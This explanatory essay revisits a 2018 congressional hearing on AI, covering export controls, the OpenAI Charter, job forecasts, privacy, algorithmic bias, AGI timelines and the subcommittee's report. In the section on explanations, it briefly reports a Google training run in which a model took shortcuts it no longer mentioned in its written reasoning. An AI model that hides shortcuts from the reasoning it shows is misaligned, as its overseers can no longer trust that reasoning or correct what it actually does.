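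Clark also asked Congress for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", but didn't say which weights he meant. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. This request departed further from his 2018 position than his support for chip controls did, because weights are as easy to copy as any other software. A legal restriction may help while a company keeps its weights on guarded servers, but it can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. The Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 that covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, the month before Clark testified.

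A year later, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers on Anthropic itself, imposing a license requirement on the company's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos is good at finding security holes in software, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that Amazon had alerted the government to a possible way around those safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The restrictions covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and in effect they forced both models offline. The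 department restored access for some trusted partners after two weeks and withdrew the controls on June 30.

The department relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Congress passed that act within four months of the hearing, and it lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. So Issa soon got much of the authority he had asked about, but its reach is still disputed. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department's export office had previously held that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Under that view, letting foreigners use a model on an American server may not be an export.

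Clark had said that nobody could control a specific thing with this technology, yet the department controlled two named models for 18 days. It could because Anthropic kept them on servers and had not published the weights. Clark and his co-authors described this kind of central access in 2018 as a way for developers to limit what their users do. It also means that a government needs to send a letter to only one company. A letter would have been useless against a model that people had already downloaded, and the department's letter did nothing to stop other developers from working out how to build something like Mythos.

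### The OpenAI Charter and the White House Accord

Clark ended his written testimony with the full text of the OpenAI Charter, published nine days before the hearing. He offered it as an example of another norm he wanted to encourage, writing that it should become "easier and more acceptable" for companies to commit publicly to standards that match the technology's impact. People can at least hold a company to a public promise, even if no law requires it.

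The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the benefit of all, to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, which would typically mean the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

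OpenAI has stayed at the leading edge of research, as it said it must, and has published less, as it said it expected to. The non-profit set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a corporation must weigh its public mission against the financial interests of its shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with a primary duty to humanity. The original non-profit kept control but only about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI still does safety research, but it disbanded its team on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

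The promise to stop competing is the most unusual one, but it restrains OpenAI very little because OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions have been met. In his June 2025 testimony, Clark wrote that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", which is inside the two-year window, and Anthropic regards itself as safety-conscious. OpenAI went on competing. This didn't clearly break the promise, since "could be" is weaker than a better-than-even chance, and Clark's "powerful AI" may not be AGI as the Charter defines it.

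The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary, but it will be easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also have a reason besides ethics to comply, because they saw in June what the government could do to Anthropic. Shapiro made a similar point in 2018 when Issa asked him about privacy standards, saying that sometimes "the concern that government will act does drive industry to act". Oddly, the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

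## Where did the witnesses disagree, and what did the subcommittee adopt?

All four witnesses spoke about jobs. Kelly had already quoted two alarming estimates in her opening statement. McKinsey estimated that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need new occupations, and a 2013 Oxford study put about 47 percent of US jobs at risk. The Oxford study estimated how many jobs computers could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many employers would automate. In his written testimony, Shapiro cited a lower figure from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which rated 14 percent of its members' jobs "highly automatable". The OECD had looked at the tasks that individual workers do, which vary a great deal even among people with the same job title.

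### Job forecasts and retraining

Clark wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI would be good or bad for workers. As evidence, he gave forecasts from the World Economic Forum, the research firm Gartner and McKinsey, all of which he took from a chart in MIT Technology Review.

| Forecast | Jobs destroyed | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, by 2020 | 7 million | 2 million | 5 million lost |
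| Gartner, by 2020 | 1.8 million | 2.3 million | 0.5 million gained |
| McKinsey, by 2030 | 400–800 million | 555–890 million | Between 245 million lost and 490 million gained |

These forecasts measure different things, so they disagree less than Clark suggested. The World Economic Forum's 2016 report covered only 15 large economies and counted job losses from every major labor-market change the Forum expected. McKinsey estimated that rising incomes, aging populations and new investment might create 555 to 890 million jobs, but Clark wrote that AI could create them. Only Gartner's figures were about AI alone.

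Employment in 2020 could not settle the question because of the pandemic. The International Labour Organization estimated that the pandemic eliminated working hours equal to about 255 million full-time jobs that year, some 50 times the net loss the World Economic Forum had predicted. Even in a normal year, a count of jobs doesn't show which ones AI created or destroyed.

Clark told Kelly that he had no good model of how many jobs would be lost to a new industrial robot, just an intuition that there would be some. Economists knew more than this implied. Buchanan, in *Prepared Testimony*, cited a 2017 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo on almost exactly that question. They compared local labor markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, using each area's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to robots. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people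 in work by about 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. This would have given Kelly a better starting point than an intuition, though it is an average over many places and years, so it can't predict what will happen in one town, and industrial robots are not the same thing as AI.

Buchanan wrote that studies had found that lost jobs were not replaced in practice, but told the subcommittee only that replacement "did not immediately occur", at least in one instance. Shapiro wrote that "many more new jobs will be created" but gave no source. In person he stressed that many of the jobs that disappear will be unpleasant, such as making pizza dough in a cold, sterile room. He wanted more apprenticeships, as in Germany, and perhaps incentives for people to move to where the work is.

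Shapiro also named customer service centers and basic programming as work that people might retrain for, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. Neither looks like a safe choice now. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) that US undergraduate enrollment in computer science fell by more than 12 percent in the fall of 2026. AI may not be the only cause of either decline, but both show how hard it is to choose what to retrain people for, which is why Clark wanted better forecasts.

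Clark's own training proposals mostly aimed to produce more AI researchers. Applications for AI doctorates at Berkeley had risen from 474 in 2011 to 2,229 in 2018, while admissions rose from 13 to 46, so the share of applicants admitted fell from 2.7 to 2.1 percent. He asked the government to pay for more doctoral fellowships, including for students from abroad, and suggested endowing places directly at strong universities to spare professors the work of applying for grants. He also wanted small sums to help public universities create start-up funds like Berkeley's The House, which had backed more than 50 companies since 2016. He asked for more worker retraining too, warning that regions that lose jobs to automation and get none back may turn to political extremism.

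Fellowships pay for students but don't help universities keep the faculty who teach them, and Clark wrote that companies were hiring people away from universities. James Kurose of the National Science Foundation told the subcommittee in March that keeping doctoral students in academia was always a challenge, according to the House Oversight Committee. The AI Index's 2024 report found that about 71 percent of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from about 41 percent in 2011.

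### Privacy and safe harbors

Shapiro defended the exchange of personal data for free or cheaper services. He said the supermarket chain Kroger knew everything he bought and sent him coupons he valued, and he thought such deals were fine if made "with our eyes open". But he admitted that he had long ago stopped reading websites' click-through agreements because nobody could understand them. He proposed standard grades of privacy, such as platinum, gold and silver, that people could choose between at a glance.

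Buchanan told Kelly that a company or government body that "cannot protect the data" should not collect it. Shapiro's coupon example doesn't address this risk, since a shopper who agrees to a discount hasn't agreed to a data breach or to the store later using the data for another purpose. But Buchanan's rule is hard to apply because no organization can guarantee that hackers won't get in. When Kelly asked what Congress should do, Buchanan suggested starting by measuring how American companies store, secure and process people's data, and didn't propose a law.

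Shapiro was much harsher about Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect five weeks after the hearing. He said it was "going to kill people" by stopping hospitals from sending each other medical information. The law restricts the use of health data but makes an exception for medical care.

Issa then asked about safe harbors, rules that limit a company's legal liability if it follows agreed practices. Shapiro welcomed the idea and compared it to the law that limits a credit card holder's liability to $50, which he said had helped people overcome their fear of using cards. The example weakens his case, because that law protects customers and leaves most of the cost of fraud with card companies, giving them a good reason to prevent it. Under Issa's safe harbor, more of the cost would fall on the people whom the protected companies harmed.

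Buchanan supported safe harbors only for practices that really protect privacy and security, and said companies were a long way from those. He feared that everyone would agree on poor practices and "think our work is done". Issa answered with the story of a man who lost a limb to a lathe made in 1932 and sued its manufacturer some 50 years later. Issa thought it unfair to judge an old machine by new standards, but Buchanan was worried about practices that were already inadequate by 2018 standards. Issa also limited his example to "fire-and-forget" products, which the maker no longer owns or controls. This excludes any AI system that runs on its developer's servers.

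Lyons said she had no comment on safe harbors specifically, though she thought best practices were important. Clark didn't answer the question aloud. The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach to Issa's and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Explanations, bias and predicting crime

Hurd asked whether the first rule of ethical AI should be that people can understand how an algorithm reached its decision. Buchanan said there is often a trade-off between how well a system explains itself and how well it works. He said a patient might not care how a program detects cancer if it does so very well, but explanations matter a lot where bias is a danger. According to the House Oversight Committee, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had raised the same dilemma in February, when he asked subcommittee members whether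 they would want their child diagnosed by a transparent system that was 80 percent accurate or an opaque one that was 99 percent accurate.

Clark preferred to ask whether a system's decisions were "sensible". Disaster workers have to improvise, he said, and can't always explain why they did something, but people trust them because of their training. He thought appropriate people could train AI systems to earn similar trust. The comparison leaves out much of what makes people trust professionals, including exams, licenses and the threat of losing their jobs. It also assumes that a trained system will fail in roughly the ways a trained person would, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's warning about "alien" mistakes.

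Issa wanted algorithms that people could question. He played a recording of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, and complained that HAL "didn't have to answer honestly". Current AI models readily explain themselves in plain English, but still not always honestly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

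On bias, Clark said that before a city uses a speech recognition system, it should check how well the system works for the residents least represented in the data. He also wanted a more diverse group of people building AI. Lyons added that bias can enter through the data and the algorithm, and can also appear in the technology's effects on people who had no part in developing it. Buchanan thought that much of the work was in defining bias.

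Software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime shows why he was right. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that one such program wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose police later rearrest 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group high risk and is right about 30 of them, and it labels 20 in the second and is right about 12. In each group, the label is right 60 percent of the time, and the program identifies 60 percent of the people police later rearrest. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 40 percent, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent. Even with better software,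 someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

Hurd asked whether governments should be allowed to use such predictions at all. Shapiro said it depended on the situation, and that they made sense for airport security but perhaps not for deciding whether to release prisoners. Clark said researchers could see what had gone wrong with OpenAI's table-pulling robot, but a system that predicts crime might be making "completely bananas decisions" without anyone finding out. He urged caution but agreed with Shapiro that there might be exceptions.

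Buchanan was the most critical. He repeated a description of machine learning as "money laundering for bias", because it takes in biased data and returns results that look impartial. He was especially concerned about secret, proprietary systems that influence prison sentences. Secrecy was also less justified for these systems than in Etzioni's medical example. Three months earlier, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as the program ProPublica had examined.

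Lyons said the Partnership on AI had not yet formed a position but that any discussion had to include the affected communities. A year later, the Partnership published a report advising courts not to rely on these tools alone when deciding whether to detain someone.

### When would general AI arrive?

Hurd asked Lyons to name the next technical milestone. She chose AI that could handle "more generalized tasks" than the narrow systems of the day, and said it was "probably decades" away. She said this was her own view, not the Partnership's, and that others on the panel might disagree. In February, Etzioni had said it would be "a major breakthrough" to build a system that could work on many tasks without retraining for each one, and that researchers were very far from it.

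That milestone came quickly. Two months after the hearing, OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models, which still needed extra training for each task. In 2020 it released GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing only an instruction or a few examples. Clark co-wrote the GPT-3 paper with many others. By November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's general-purpose model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859 (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

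Lyons may have meant something closer to human-level intelligence, which the February witnesses also put at least 20 years away. Ian Buck of NVIDIA compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Forecasters now expect it much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

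### The subcommittee's 2018 report

Hurd had said a summary of the hearings would appear in the coming weeks, according to Route Fifty, but it took five months. Hurd and Kelly (2018), in *Rise of the Machines*, limited their examples to narrow AI because witnesses had described more general systems as underdeveloped. They mainly recommended that the government spend more on research, asking for a "steady increase" without giving an amount. Kelly had asked the February witnesses for an amount, and the closest answer came from Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, who suggested that raising the National Science Foundation's funding from $3 billion to $6 billion would be hugely effective.

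Much of the report resembles what Clark had asked for, but he was rarely the only witness to ask for it:

| Idea in the 2018 report | Witnesses who had raised it |
|---|---|
| More research funding | Clark, Khosrowshahi, Buck, and Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech |
| Support for more graduate students | Clark, Khosrowshahi |
| Prize competitions | Clark, Buck, Etzioni |
| Standards, with NIST as a "key player" | Clark (NIST as lead measurer), Isbell (standards for proper use) |
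| Open government data | Khosrowshahi, Buck |
| Algorithms that people can inspect | Isbell, Buchanan |

Clark's influence is most plausible in the passage on standards, where Hurd and Kelly also write that the AI Index's data will be "critical" as historical context. Clark had proposed a role for NIST, and he helped to run the Index. But congressional staff could easily have thought of NIST, the government's own standards agency, without a witness suggesting it. Hurd and Kelly don't name Clark, and they mention OpenAI only as a co-author of the report on malicious uses of AI.

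They left out several of his ideas. They did not propose reviving the OTA or recommend shared ethical norms, which had been his first recommendation. They did not mention safe harbors, and they encouraged retraining without mentioning university start-up funds or students from abroad. The omission of foreign students is striking because Shapiro and Etzioni had also asked for more openness to skilled immigrants, and Kelly had criticized the Trump administration's "hostility to immigrants" in March. They may have left that argument out because both parties were signing the report.

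Intel urged Congress to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which makes nonsensitive federal data freely available. Hurd and Kelly endorsed the bill, and it became law in January 2019. Shapiro suggested that Congress could set national goals through a "sense of Congress", a statement without legal force. In December 2020 the House passed one on AI strategy that Hurd and Kelly had sponsored.

On regulation, Hurd and Kelly's report is closer to Shapiro's position than to Clark's. They praise the hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s and say the government should first check whether existing laws already cover a risk. They also say that "a widely agreed upon standard for measuring the safety and security" of AI products should come before any new regulations, whereas Clark saw measurement as a way to regulate in time.

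The condition makes sense because a regulator can't enforce a safety rule without some way to tell whether a product is safe. But the report doesn't specify who has to agree or how widely, so a company that opposes regulation could delay it by disputing the standard. Congress later told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and describes how an organization should think about risk, but it doesn't set a test that a product can pass or fail. The three main bills of late 2026 would create a regulator without waiting for an agreed standard.
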